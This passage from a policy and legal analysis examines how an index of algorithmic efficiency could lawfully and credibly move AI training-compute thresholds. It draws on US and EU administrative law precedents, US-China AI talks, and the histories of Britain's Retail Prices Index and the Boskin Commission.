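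The council's consensus rule would make the body hard to capture. The director would serve four years. The council could recall the director sooner, but presumably neither government could do so alone. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had less protection. But the director could serve a second term only if both governments agreed, so a director who wanted one would have to avoid annoying either. A single longer term would remove that incentive.

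Either government could easily block the technical body's work. The council's two members pay for the budget and must both agree to it, so either could cut off the body's funding by refusing. One refusal could also keep an outdated limit in place indefinitely. When the World Bank altered China's rank in *Doing Business*, it had many other members who could complain, but a council of two would have no neutral majority to object.

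The two governments could also agree too readily on a limit that suited their own developers, and every other country would need both inspectors' approval for a run above 10²² FLOP. Scher and his colleagues would allow more council members. Adding members would make such a bargain harder but would also add vetoes. The Montreal voting rule is better because it requires support from two groups of countries without letting any one country stop a change.

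Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. In their summary, they suggest starting with small steps, such as secure communication between the two governments and advance notice of large training runs.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

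The United States and China formally established a dialogue on AI when President Xi visited Washington in September, and also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while Beijing called it an AI dialogue. Both said its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

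Ahead of the next presidential meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That would be a useful start for an index, because its keeper would need comparable tests of capability.

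The main result Bessent described afterwards was an understanding that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

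None of these accounts mentions compute limits or a measure of algorithmic progress. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, and probably assign technical staff. An index would require the same arrangements for information that companies guard more closely. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

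### Independence, openness and pressure

An international body funded by governments would be formally independent of developers, but governments often defend their companies' interests. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel includes industry experts because they know the products, and an AI body would want engineers from the largest developers for the same reason. It could ask them for written advice but exclude them from the final calculation.

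The metrology system is a good model for openness because its methods and comparison results are public. The secret model tests in the MIRI draft would not meet that standard. Secrecy may be justified when publishing a result would help somebody build a dangerous model, but outsiders, including any country not on the council, would then have to trust the director.

An international body would face different political pressure from a national agency. No president could dismiss the director of a properly designed one, but a government could withhold money or leave. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. An index could survive the loss of most members, but probably not the loss of the United States. The UN panel's report cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, according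 to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

### Getting the data across borders

Getting data would be the hardest part for an international body. It has no police or courts of its own, so it can collect developers' figures only if their governments require disclosure and then pass the figures on. Neither step is likely soon. The United States has no compulsory survey of training compute, and if an American agency ran one under a promise of statistical confidentiality, that promise would probably prevent it from sharing individual returns with an international body.

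The figures are also more sensitive between governments than between companies. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, and on 16 November it extended the restrictions to remote access to certain chips, to stop Chinese companies from avoiding them by renting computing power abroad. An honest Chinese report of training compute could show American officials how well the restrictions were working, and perhaps which companies had got around them. Beijing would have good reason to refuse to report the total or to understate it. An understated total would make the index too high, so everybody's threshold would be too low.

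The MIRI draft would solve the problem of access by giving inspectors the code and data on site. The technical body would also share information about declared runs with both governments, to help them check each other. A French developer might reasonably fear that its methods would reach American and Chinese competitors. The draft provides for access logs and forbids inspectors to take data away, but inspectors could still remember any new method they understood.

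A more modest arrangement would keep the returns in their home countries. Each country's keeper would calculate its own figures by a common method, and the international body would compare the keepers using shared test cases and publish the combined index. The index would still have to average several models to hide individual figures. The test cases would check the keepers' calculations but not their honesty, so the arrangement would work only if each country trusted the others' inspectors.

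Until governments agree to that, an international body could start with open models. The institutes' network could test the ones whose developers publish their training details. It could then use those details to work out how much compute each model took to train, and certify the result without asking any government for secrets. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the index would cover some of China's work even though China hasn't joined the network. It would leave out closed models and open ones whose developers disclose too little, and a national regulator would have to rely on its own index keeper for those.

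## Can the law let an index move a threshold?

In the United States, Congress could probably let a government index move a compute threshold if a statute clearly said so. A private group's figure couldn't bind anybody until an agency adopted it. Since June 2026, the more legal force an American index has, the easier it is for the President to fire the person who keeps it. EU law also restricts outside bodies, but it lets legislators protect the people who run them.

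### After Chevron

Under Chevron deference, named after the 1984 case that established it, courts had to accept a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous law if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains the change with a dispute about motors. A law let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department decided that motors of up to 3 horsepower were small, and manufacturers sued, arguing that the limit should be 1 horsepower. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so the department won. Today a court would probably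 compare the two definitions and pick the better one.

"Frontier model" is at least as vague as "small electric motor". Suppose Congress regulated frontier models without giving a number, and an agency set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, then lowered it to 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later because algorithms had improved 6x a year. A developer could argue that a model two years behind the leaders isn't at the frontier. That is a reasonable reading of the word, and a court would not defer to the agency's interpretation.

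The agency would be much safer in court if the law told it to reset the threshold every year to keep covering models of the same ability. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. Judges would then check that the agency had stayed within its instructions and reasoned properly.

A law can describe what an index would measure without giving any agency the power to set it. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute to match the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. If a federal law used that wording but gave no agency the power to decide how much compute was enough each year, developers could challenge every yearly figure.

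Congress could also make the power too narrow. An agency that may only change the number of operations couldn't switch to tests of ability if training compute stopped being a useful guide. A very broad power could run into the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used that name in 2022, when it rejected a rule on power plant emissions. An agency that went far beyond what Congress had in mind might lose in the same way.

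### A tariff that followed measured costs

Congress can't give away its power to make laws, but it can leave decisions to others if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. That test comes from the Supreme Court's *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company v. United States* (1928), which concerned a tariff that worked much like an indexed threshold.

Under the Tariff Act of 1922, the President could raise or lower an import duty to equal the difference between the cost of making a product in America and the cost of making it in the main competing country. The Tariff Commission first had to investigate the costs and hold a public hearing. In 1924 President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, which came mainly from Germany, from four cents a pound to six. An importer sued to recover the extra two cents a pound.

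The importer argued that nobody could find a difference in costs "as a fact", because every stage of the calculation involved a choice. For instance, a factory that makes two products at once can only divide its costs between them arbitrarily. Critics could make the same objection to the choice of benchmarks for an efficiency index. The Court accepted that the difference might be hard to fix exactly, but thought Congress had made it perfectly clear what the President was supposed to look for.

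*Hampton* is good authority for a threshold that follows a difficult measurement, but weaker authority for an automatic trigger, because the Tariff Commission only advised and the President decided each change. Social Security's benefit formula, which Congress wrote itself, is the better precedent for an automatic trigger.

The 1922 law also set a useful limit of 50% on how far a duty could move from the rate Congress had set. The rise from four cents to six used all of it. The government pointed out that exact costs often didn't matter, since it was enough to know that the difference exceeded the limit. A yearly limit on changes to a threshold would make exact estimates of algorithmic progress matter less in the same way. If a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could fall by no more than a factor of three in a year, then estimates of 3x, 6x and 60x would all give 3.3 × 10²⁵ after the first year. A limit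 on the total change, like the tariff's, would work badly because the threshold would reach it too soon. With progress of 6x a year, a threshold that could never fall below half its original value would reach that minimum in under five months.

The courts have rarely enforced the intelligible-principle test strictly. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, calls it "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the important policy choices and leave only details to agencies. An index law might survive even that test if Congress chose the level of ability and the division rule and left the measuring to the keeper. It would be harder to argue that the choice between catch-up and frontier progress is a detail.

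### When a private group supplies the number

The best guide to private index keepers is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate by a formula:

contribution rate = fund's projected expenses ÷ companies' projected revenue

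The rate for early 2022 was 25.2%, so a company with $10 million of the relevant revenue owed $2.52 million. A private nonprofit company does most of the calculation. It adds up the revenue figures that the phone companies send in, estimates the expenses under the FCC's rules, and submits both to the FCC.

An advocacy group argued that the FCC had handed government power to a private company. The Court disagreed, six to three, relying on two cases about coal. In 1936 it struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the others. In 1940 it upheld a replacement that let boards of coal companies propose prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

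The test is whether the private body's recommendation can take effect "without an agency's say-so". The agency must really have the power to refuse, but it can approve every recommendation it receives, and the Court refused to count how often the FCC had said no.

If a law set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP divided by whatever figure Epoch AI publishes, the research group's figure would bind developers with no agency involved, and the law would probably fail this test. Epoch AI has less of a stake in the result than the coal producers had, but the Court objects to private bodies governing, whatever their motives. The group's supporters could cite the old rules on credit ratings, but the rating agencies graded bonds mainly for investors, whereas an efficiency index might exist only to set the threshold.

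An agency's silence wouldn't be a safe form of approval either. The FCC's rules treat its rate as "deemed approved" after 14 days, and the challengers argued that this let the private company's numbers through unexamined. The Court rejected that argument because the FCC had reviewed the projections and published the rate before the 14 days began. If a law let a research group's figure take effect unless an agency objected within two weeks, there would be no such earlier review.

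So an agency would have to sign each value. That is a small burden, and a research group could still do nearly all the work. The same judgment is also encouraging for laws that need to keep up with technology. The subsidised services "evolve" under the law as technology advances, and the Court thought Congress was right to allow this, since a programme limited to landlines would have become obsolete.

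### Public comments and lawsuits over the method

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that changes a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them, and wait at least 30 to 60 days after publishing the final version. According to *Legal Considerations*, the process takes from several months to several years before that wait. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews the most important rules, which typically adds several months. If an update took nine months and algorithms improved 6x a year, the new threshold would be almost four times too high when it took effect.

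Congress can shorten or remove these steps by statute. A better solution would be for the agency to invite comments once, on the formula, and then publish each new value as a calculation, roughly as the FCC does with its quarterly rate. This would work only while the formula left little to judgement. If the agency switched benchmarks or dropped a family of models, it would be changing the rule, and developers could fairly demand another chance to comment.

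In *United States v. George S. Bush & Co., Inc* (1940), the Supreme Court considered a dispute over how the Tariff Commission had compared Japanese and American costs for canned clams. The Commission used Japanese invoices from December 1930 to September 1932 but converted the yen prices into dollars at the average exchange rate for 1932 alone, after the yen had started to fall. That made Japanese clams look cheaper and justified a higher duty. A lower court called the mismatch of periods an error. The Supreme Court found nothing in the law that required matching periods and refused to second-guess the President's judgment.

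An agency couldn't count on that today, because the 1946 act lets courts overturn decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the agency looked at the evidence and explained its choice, not whether they would have picked the same method. A keeper that used Scher's weighted average instead of his much lower median would have to explain why.

Confidential data would make such a case awkward. Courts generally expect an agency to disclose the important data behind a rule, and a developer suing over the index would want to see its rivals' compute figures. If the keeper had collected them under a promise of statistical confidentiality, it might be unable to show them even to the developer's lawyers. Publishing a test dataset would help by letting anyone check the formula, but it wouldn't prove the real figures were right.

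If the index is only advice, a developer may be unable to challenge it in court. In 1992 the Supreme Court refused to review the 1990 census totals under the Administrative Procedure Act, although the way the government counted people serving overseas had cost Massachusetts a seat in Congress. The totals had no legal effect until the President sent them to Congress, and the President isn't an agency under the act. A developer would likewise have to wait until the regulator changed the threshold before suing.

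### Who can fire the keeper?

The law gives the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so President Trump didn't need a reason to dismiss Erika McEntarfer. An obvious fix would be to let a president remove an index keeper only for misconduct, as Congress had done for many agencies until recently.

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he didn't claim any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The Court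 overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected FTC commissioners.

The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the Court in *Slaughter* didn't need to define the limits of executive power. It noted that some offices might have no executive power, and cited an earlier case that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A keeper that only gathered figures and published a number might fit that description, and Congress might still be able to protect its head from removal. No court has ruled on such a body since *Slaughter*.

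A binding index would be much harder to protect. In 1985 Congress created an automatic trigger for federal budget cuts. If the forecast deficit exceeded a yearly limit, the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, reported how much to cut, and the President had to order those cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General was executing the law when he made these estimates, which an official removable only by Congress could not do. The following year Congress gave the job to the President's own Office of Management and Budget. An automatic trigger for AI could end up in the President's own office for the same reason.

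The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is still an exception. On the day of *Slaughter*, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) says the Court ruled more narrowly, because the administration hadn't let Cook argue her case. A new index keeper couldn't claim a tradition like the Fed's, which goes back to the country's first national banks.

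Congress would therefore have to either give the index legal force and accept that the President can fire its keeper, or keep the index advisory and have some chance of protecting the keeper from being fired. Using a private nonprofit wouldn't avoid this choice, because the President can fire the head of the agency that has to approve the nonprofit's figure.

Procedural rules are less vulnerable. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. If four of a board's five members had to approve any change of method, a president who replaced one or two of them couldn't rewrite the formula. The president could still dismiss enough members to stop the board from acting. To remove the incentive to do so, the statute should set a default, such as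 having the threshold keep falling at the last certified rate.

The Court also didn't say in *Slaughter* whether a president can directly remove officials whom a department head appoints, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the decision may affect civil service protections. If the index depended on career statisticians to resist pressure, their job protections might matter more than their director's.

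### What EU law allows

Under Article 290 of the EU's main treaty, legislators can let the European Commission amend "non-essential" parts of a law by delegated act, but they must define the power's aims, content, scope and duration. In a 2012 case about patrols at sea borders, the Court of Justice said that essential parts are those that require political choices.

Article 51 of the AI Act clearly allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by delegated act. Its power to replace the figure with a formula that updates automatically is more doubtful. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to each delegated act, and can extend that to six. If the Commission adopted a formula, they could object to the formula but not to the values it later produced. It would be safer for legislators to write the formula into the Act.

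The EU has done something similar with its own officials' pay. Member governments used to vote each year on a rise calculated by a formula. In 2009 they approved 1.85% when the formula gave 3.7%, and the Court of Justice annulled their decision because they had no discretion to depart from the formula. A reform that took effect in 2014 ended the vote, and salaries now change each year according to a Eurostat calculation.

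The Meroni doctrine, from a 1958 case about scrap metal, would limit what the law could delegate to an outside keeper. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its bill. The High Authority admitted that it adopted the bodies' figures and could add nothing to them, and the Court annulled the bill. It held that an institution can delegate clearly defined tasks if it can check the results against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the outside body would then be making policy.

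By comparison, an American agency may approve a private body's figures every time, as long as it could refuse. If the Commission had no means of checking an index it adopted, it would be in much the same position as the High Authority, so it would need staff who could recalculate the values. The Commission or the legislators would also have to keep the choice of method, since so much of the result depends on it.

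The Court relaxed the doctrine in January 2014. EU legislators had let the European Securities and Markets Authority restrict short selling in emergencies. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. Britain objected that the agency had too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the agency was a public body created by EU legislators, the agency had to meet precise conditions and consult others, its measures were temporary, and judges could review them.

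EU legislators could therefore probably create an agency that certified a binding index under detailed criteria. Giving the same power to Epoch AI or METR would look too much like the scrap scheme. The short-selling precedent isn't a perfect fit, because those measures had to expire or be renewed every few months, while a cut to a compute threshold would be permanent.

European judges are more willing to protect officials from removal. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early, because the threat of early removal could make a supervisor obey the government. The ruling relied on EU data protection law, which requires supervisors to be independent. Legislators who wanted the same protection for an index keeper would have to add a similar requirement to the AI Act.

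### Three ways to write the law

A legislature could give an index three degrees of legal force:

- **Automatic trigger:** the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP divided by the latest index value.
- **Rebuttable presumption:** the regulator must adopt that result within 60 days, unless it publishes evidence that a different number would better match the law's aim.
- **Advice:** the regulator must consider the index when it reviews the threshold.

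California and the EU are closest to the last of these today, though neither has an index to consider.

| Draft | Main legal risk in the US | Main legal risk in the EU | Where political pressure would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | A private keeper's figure can't bind, and a public keeper probably can't have protection from dismissal | The Commission might lack the power to adopt it, and an outside keeper might have too much discretion | The keeper and the formula |
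| Rebuttable presumption | Lawsuits whether the regulator follows the index or departs from it | The Commission must be able to check the figure | The regulator, which must give public reasons |
| Advice | Little for the keeper; the regulator still needs clear power to change the number | Little | The regulator, which can do nothing |

Suppose the index stands at 36 after two years, which sets the threshold at 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A government wants to exempt a favoured company whose model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the automatic trigger, the government would have to get the index below 20. Leaving out the doubtful LLaMA 3.1 results might be just enough. The change would look technical, and few outsiders would notice who gained.

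With a presumption, the government could pressure the regulator rather than interfere with the index. The regulator would have to publish its reasons for setting a threshold above 5 × 10²⁴, and rivals or campaigners could challenge the decision in court if they could show that it harmed them. If the index is only advice, the regulator can leave the threshold at 10²⁶ without giving reasons.

The automatic trigger also handles honest errors poorly. If the keeper later finds that the index should have been 16, developers with models between 2.8 × 10²⁴ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP will already have had legal duties that should never have applied to them. A regulator working under a presumption could have caught the error and set a different number. But it could also mistakenly reject a correct value, and a regulator short of staff would be tempted to.

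The stakes depend on what the law requires above the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes using a compute threshold only as a first filter, as do Heim and Koessler. American courts allow an agency less discretion when it holds more power, so an automatic trigger would be easier to defend for a reporting duty than for a licence to train.

A presumption seems the best of these for a legislature that doesn't fully trust either the keeper or the regulator. Most of its strength would come from the 60-day deadline. American courts can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires by a set date, but they won't enforce a general duty to keep a threshold up to date. Without that deadline, a regulator could study the index indefinitely, and the presumption would in practice be only advice.

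## How should the method be published, reviewed and corrected?

A regulator that relies on an efficiency index, or a court that reviews it, has to judge whether the latest value is sound. Neither can repeat the calculation, because the keeper will have promised to keep developers' compute figures secret, but the keeper can publish nearly everything else.

### What outsiders can check

The formula and the code can be public, including the weights for each capability level and the rule for models that cheat on tests. The keeper could also publish synthetic data, meaning invented records that look like real returns, so that people can try the code. If it invents 40 models whose algorithms improve by exactly 4x a year, anyone who runs the code should get about 4x. They could then double one model's compute, or delete a family of models, and see how much the result changes. The keeper might make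 its invented data too tidy, so outsiders should supply some of the test cases.

Synthetic data can test only the formula. To check the real values, a few outsiders with the same legal duty of secrecy as the keeper's staff could calculate the index from the returns, using their own code, before each release. The keeper would then have to publish how closely their results matched its own. Because the outsiders would already hold the returns, they would notice if somebody altered the total at the last stage, as Cavallo suspected had happened in Argentina.

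The keeper could publish its code in March, stop accepting returns in April and release the value on a fixed day in June, so that nobody could choose the method after seeing the result. On the closing date it could also publish a hash of the data, which is a short code computed from a file that would change if anyone edited the file. A cleared outsider could later confirm that the keeper had used the same data. The keeper would have to add random characters to the file before computing the hash, or a rival might work out the figures by testing likely ones against the hash.

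Each value should come with an error range. If the index is 6 and the range is 4 to 9, a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold becomes 1.7 × 10²⁵, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁵. The law has to specify which figure counts, and the central estimate is a better choice than the low end of the index. Using the low end would limit the law to models that are almost certainly above the line, but developers would then gain from poor data. If they withheld figures and the range widened to between 3 and 12, the threshold would rise from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁵. The regulator can still use the range to identify models that are close calls.

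### The Retail Prices Index

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) dates from 1956. Its formula has a well-known flaw that the statisticians responsible for it can't remove until 2030.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) collects many prices for each kind of product and has to average the changes. For some products the RPI uses the Carli formula, which is the arithmetic mean of the price ratios. Newer British indexes use the Jevons formula, which is the geometric mean. Suppose one shirt doubles in price and another halves:

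Carli: (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25

Jevons: √(2 × 0.5) = 1

Carli can show a rise even when prices have returned to where they started. If two shirts cost £10 each, and one then rises to £20 while the other falls to £5, Carli gives 1.25. That looks reasonable, because buying one of each now costs £25 instead of £20. But when both prices return to £10, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and Carli gives 1.25 again. Linking the two periods gives 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, so the index has risen 56% although both shirts cost what they did originally. Jevons gives 1, which means no change. The ONS (2018) has a milder example in which two prices change and return, and Carli shows a rise of 23%.

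An efficiency index could have the same flaw. If the compute needed for one capability level falls 2-fold and for another 18-fold, the arithmetic mean is 10 and the geometric mean is 6. A 10²⁶ threshold would become 10²⁵ with the arithmetic mean or 1.7 × 10²⁵ with the geometric mean, and few legislators would read the line of code that sets which one is used.

Canada dropped the Carli formula in 1978, and none of the 30 countries the ONS surveyed in 2012 used it. In Britain the formula became a serious problem after 2010, when the ONS changed how it collected clothing prices to make the sample larger and more representative. With Carli, the new sample made clothing inflation look much higher. For about 20 items, the formula implied that prices had at least doubled by 2018, although the typical price had risen by no more than about half. An ONS official told a House of Lords committee that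 the effect was "completely unexpected", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. A trial on synthetic prices that rose and fell might have exposed it beforehand.

Since 2010, RPI inflation has averaged about one percentage point a year more than CPIH, the ONS's preferred index. The RPI's formula accounts for about 0.7 points of that. If that 0.7-point gap lasted from 2013 to 2030, the formula would raise the RPI by about 13%.

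### Why the flaw stayed

By the time the ONS considered correcting the RPI, too many people depended on it. Pensions, rents, rail fares and student loan interest rose with it, as did payments on index-linked gilts, British government bonds that protect investors against inflation. In 2012 the National Statistician, who heads the statistical service, consulted users and concluded that the formula didn't meet international standards but that users needed continuity, so the ONS would keep the formula and publish a corrected index alongside the RPI.

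In March 2013 the RPI lost its status as a National Statistic, an official mark of quality. The UK Statistics Authority's *Assessment of compliance with the Code of Practice for Official Statistics* (2013) explained that the methods fell short of international practice and that the ONS had frozen them. Yet the authority supported the freeze because existing users wanted it. People kept using the index in contracts, though it now carried a warning.

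The 2007 act that created the authority made a repair harder still by giving the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, a say over this one index. HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index Methodology* (2020) explains that the authority must consult the Bank of England before making any change to the basic calculation. If the Bank judges the change "fundamental" and "materially detrimental" to holders of certain old gilts, the change needs the Chancellor's consent. Those gilts let their holders demand early repayment after such a change, and the last of them matures in July 2030.

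In January 2019 the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fix RPI or risk breaching statutory duty* accused the authority of refusing to correct an error it admitted. The committee also wanted to stop "index-shopping" by the government. According to UK Parliament, the journalist Chris Giles had told the committee that ministers tended to use the lower index when they paid out and the RPI when they collected, as on student loans. The main exception was index-linked gilts, then a market of about £400 billion, on which the government paid the RPI.

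That March, the authority asked to bring CPIH's methods into the RPI. Two Chancellors in turn refused an early change. According to HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020), the authority can make the change without the Chancellor's consent in February 2030, and the government won't compensate bondholders. Some pension funds will lose money because they hold RPI-linked bonds but owe pensions linked to another index. The Royal Statistical Society also strongly disagreed with the plan and wanted to align the RPI with measures of households' own costs instead.

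A flawed index becomes harder to fix as more people rely on it, so the keeper of an efficiency index should look hardest for flaws in the first year or two. Developers that had planned training runs around a threshold that was too high would have the same reason as the bondholders to oppose a correction. A law should therefore let the keeper correct the method without a minister's consent, and should make clear that it refers to the index as the keeper amends it. Some British contracts allow a switch to another index only if the RPI "ceases to be published". Mondaq's *RPI* points out that this clause probably won't help anyone in 2030, because the RPI will keep its name and only its method will change.

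### The Boskin Commission

The United States found a similar bias in its consumer price index (CPI) and dealt with it faster. In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to study it. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) concluded that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. More than half of the bias came from new products and quality improvements that the index missed or caught late, and most of the rest came from shoppers switching to cheaper goods and shops.

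A bias of that size compounds. If measured inflation is 3%, a pension of $1,000 a month that rises with it would reach $1,344 in ten years, compared with $1,207 at 1.9%, the rate without the bias. Boskin and his colleagues estimated that the overstatement would add more than $1 trillion to the national debt over a dozen years.

Critics attacked the largest and least certain part of the commission's estimate. An article in The New York Review of Books argued that the Bureau of Labor Statistics already made large adjustments for quality. Some economists thought the bureau might overestimate improvements by as much as the commission thought it underestimated them. An efficiency index would be open to the same criticism, because its keeper also has to decide how much better a new model is.

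The commission's sponsor also had an interest in the answer, because a lower index would cut the deficit without anyone voting to cut pensions. A proposal to take half a point off the yearly increase had already won 46 votes in the Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposal to Trim Inflation Index Meets an Eager, and Wary, Congress*. This gave pensioners a reason to doubt the economists' findings, but it doesn't show that the findings were wrong.

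Congress never imposed the 1.1-point cut. The bureau improved its own methods, making seven changes between December 1996 and June 1999, according to GAO's *Consumer Price Index*. In January 1999 it began using the geometric mean for most products, a change that Britain has put off until 2030. The bureau had an easier job than Britain because the US Treasury had first sold inflation-linked bonds only two years earlier. The outside review worked well because the reviewers could embarrass the statisticians but had no power to set the index themselves.

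### Reviewers who lose their jobs

A one-time commission can't keep up with a method that has to change often. US air-quality law, by contrast, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on pollutants such as ozone and fine particles every five years, with advice from the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. If the agency departs from the committee's advice in any important respect, it has to explain why. The same duty to explain would suit an index keeper.

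The committee's members have had less protection than its role. President Biden's EPA dismissed all of them in 2021 and then brought two back, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members then serving, along with those of a second panel, and the EPA said it was reversing the committee's "politicization" under Biden. Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* reported that some members of the two panels had two or three years left to serve. After the dismissals, the committee had no members for more than 13 months.

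EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) names the replacements. The chairman, Tony Cox, is a consultant who led the committee in Trump's first term. Two members work for industrial companies (the steelmaker Nucor and Orion Engineered Carbons), and another practises at a retina clinic. Their advice may be good, but a developer or campaigner who disliked a review by such a committee could point to who appointed the committee, whichever party was in power.

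Federal law requires the clean air committee to exist, so an administration that dislikes it has to replace its members. It can abolish committees that lack that protection. The Commerce Department's *Federal Advisory Committees* lists 14 that the department ended on 28 February 2025, saying their purposes "have been fulfilled". They included the Federal Economic Statistics Advisory Committee, which advised the three main economic statistics agencies, another that advised the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and three at the Census Bureau. The Census advisers were unpaid apart from travel expenses, according to the Associated Press (2025), so ending their committees saved little.

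Erica Groshen, the former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, sat on one of the committees and learned by email that it had been ended. "You don't fulfill an ongoing mission by canceling this communication mechanism," she told Marketplace (2025). Former officials and advisers told The Dispatch that they worried more about a slow loss of accuracy than about partisans skewing the figures.

Neglect can have the same effect. Britain's RPI advisory committee didn't meet between 1995 and 2007, as a peer noted in Parallel Parliament's *Inflation Debate* (2019). The ONS itself called this a period of "no governance".

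A yearly review of the method, on a date written into the law, seems about right for an efficiency index. Five years between reviews would be far too long, because an index growing 6x a year would rise almost 7,800-fold in that time. The legislature, the keeper and a scientific academy could each appoint some of the reviewers, for terms that end in different years, so that no single official could replace them all at once. The reviewers would publish their advice, and the keeper would have to publish a reply.

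Britain's present use of two panels for consumer prices is worth copying. The ONS's parent authority chooses one panel's members for their technical skill, and the other panel's members represent organisations. An AI index could have similar panels, with AI developers arguing their case in public on the representative panel and independent specialists judging the formula on the technical one.

### When the first figure is wrong

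Even a well-reviewed index will sometimes have errors in its data. Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, and in January the keeper publishes an index of 6, which lowers the threshold to 1.7 × 10²⁵. In July the keeper learns that it had underestimated the compute behind an efficient model, so the index should have been 4 and the threshold 2.5 × 10²⁵. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has been complying with a law that shouldn't have covered it.

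The law could deal with this in three ways. The January figure could stand until the next yearly value. The correction could apply from July onwards, without undoing anything that happened before. Or the January figure could have no legal effect until a second reading in July. The table shows what would happen to that developer, and what would happen if the mistake had gone the other way, assuming that duties follow the current threshold.

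| Rule | Index of 6, corrected to 4 | Index of 4, corrected to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First figure stands | Covered all year | Exempt all year |
| Correction applies forward | Covered until July | Covered from July |
| Wait for a second reading | Exempt all year | Covered from July |

Letting the first figure stand gives everyone certainty for a year, but it favours whoever gained from the original mistake, including a developer that filed a false return. If a developer overstated the compute of an efficient model and the index came out at 4 instead of 6, its next model would stay exempt until January even after the keeper caught the lie. The rule would need an exception for errors that a developer caused deliberately.

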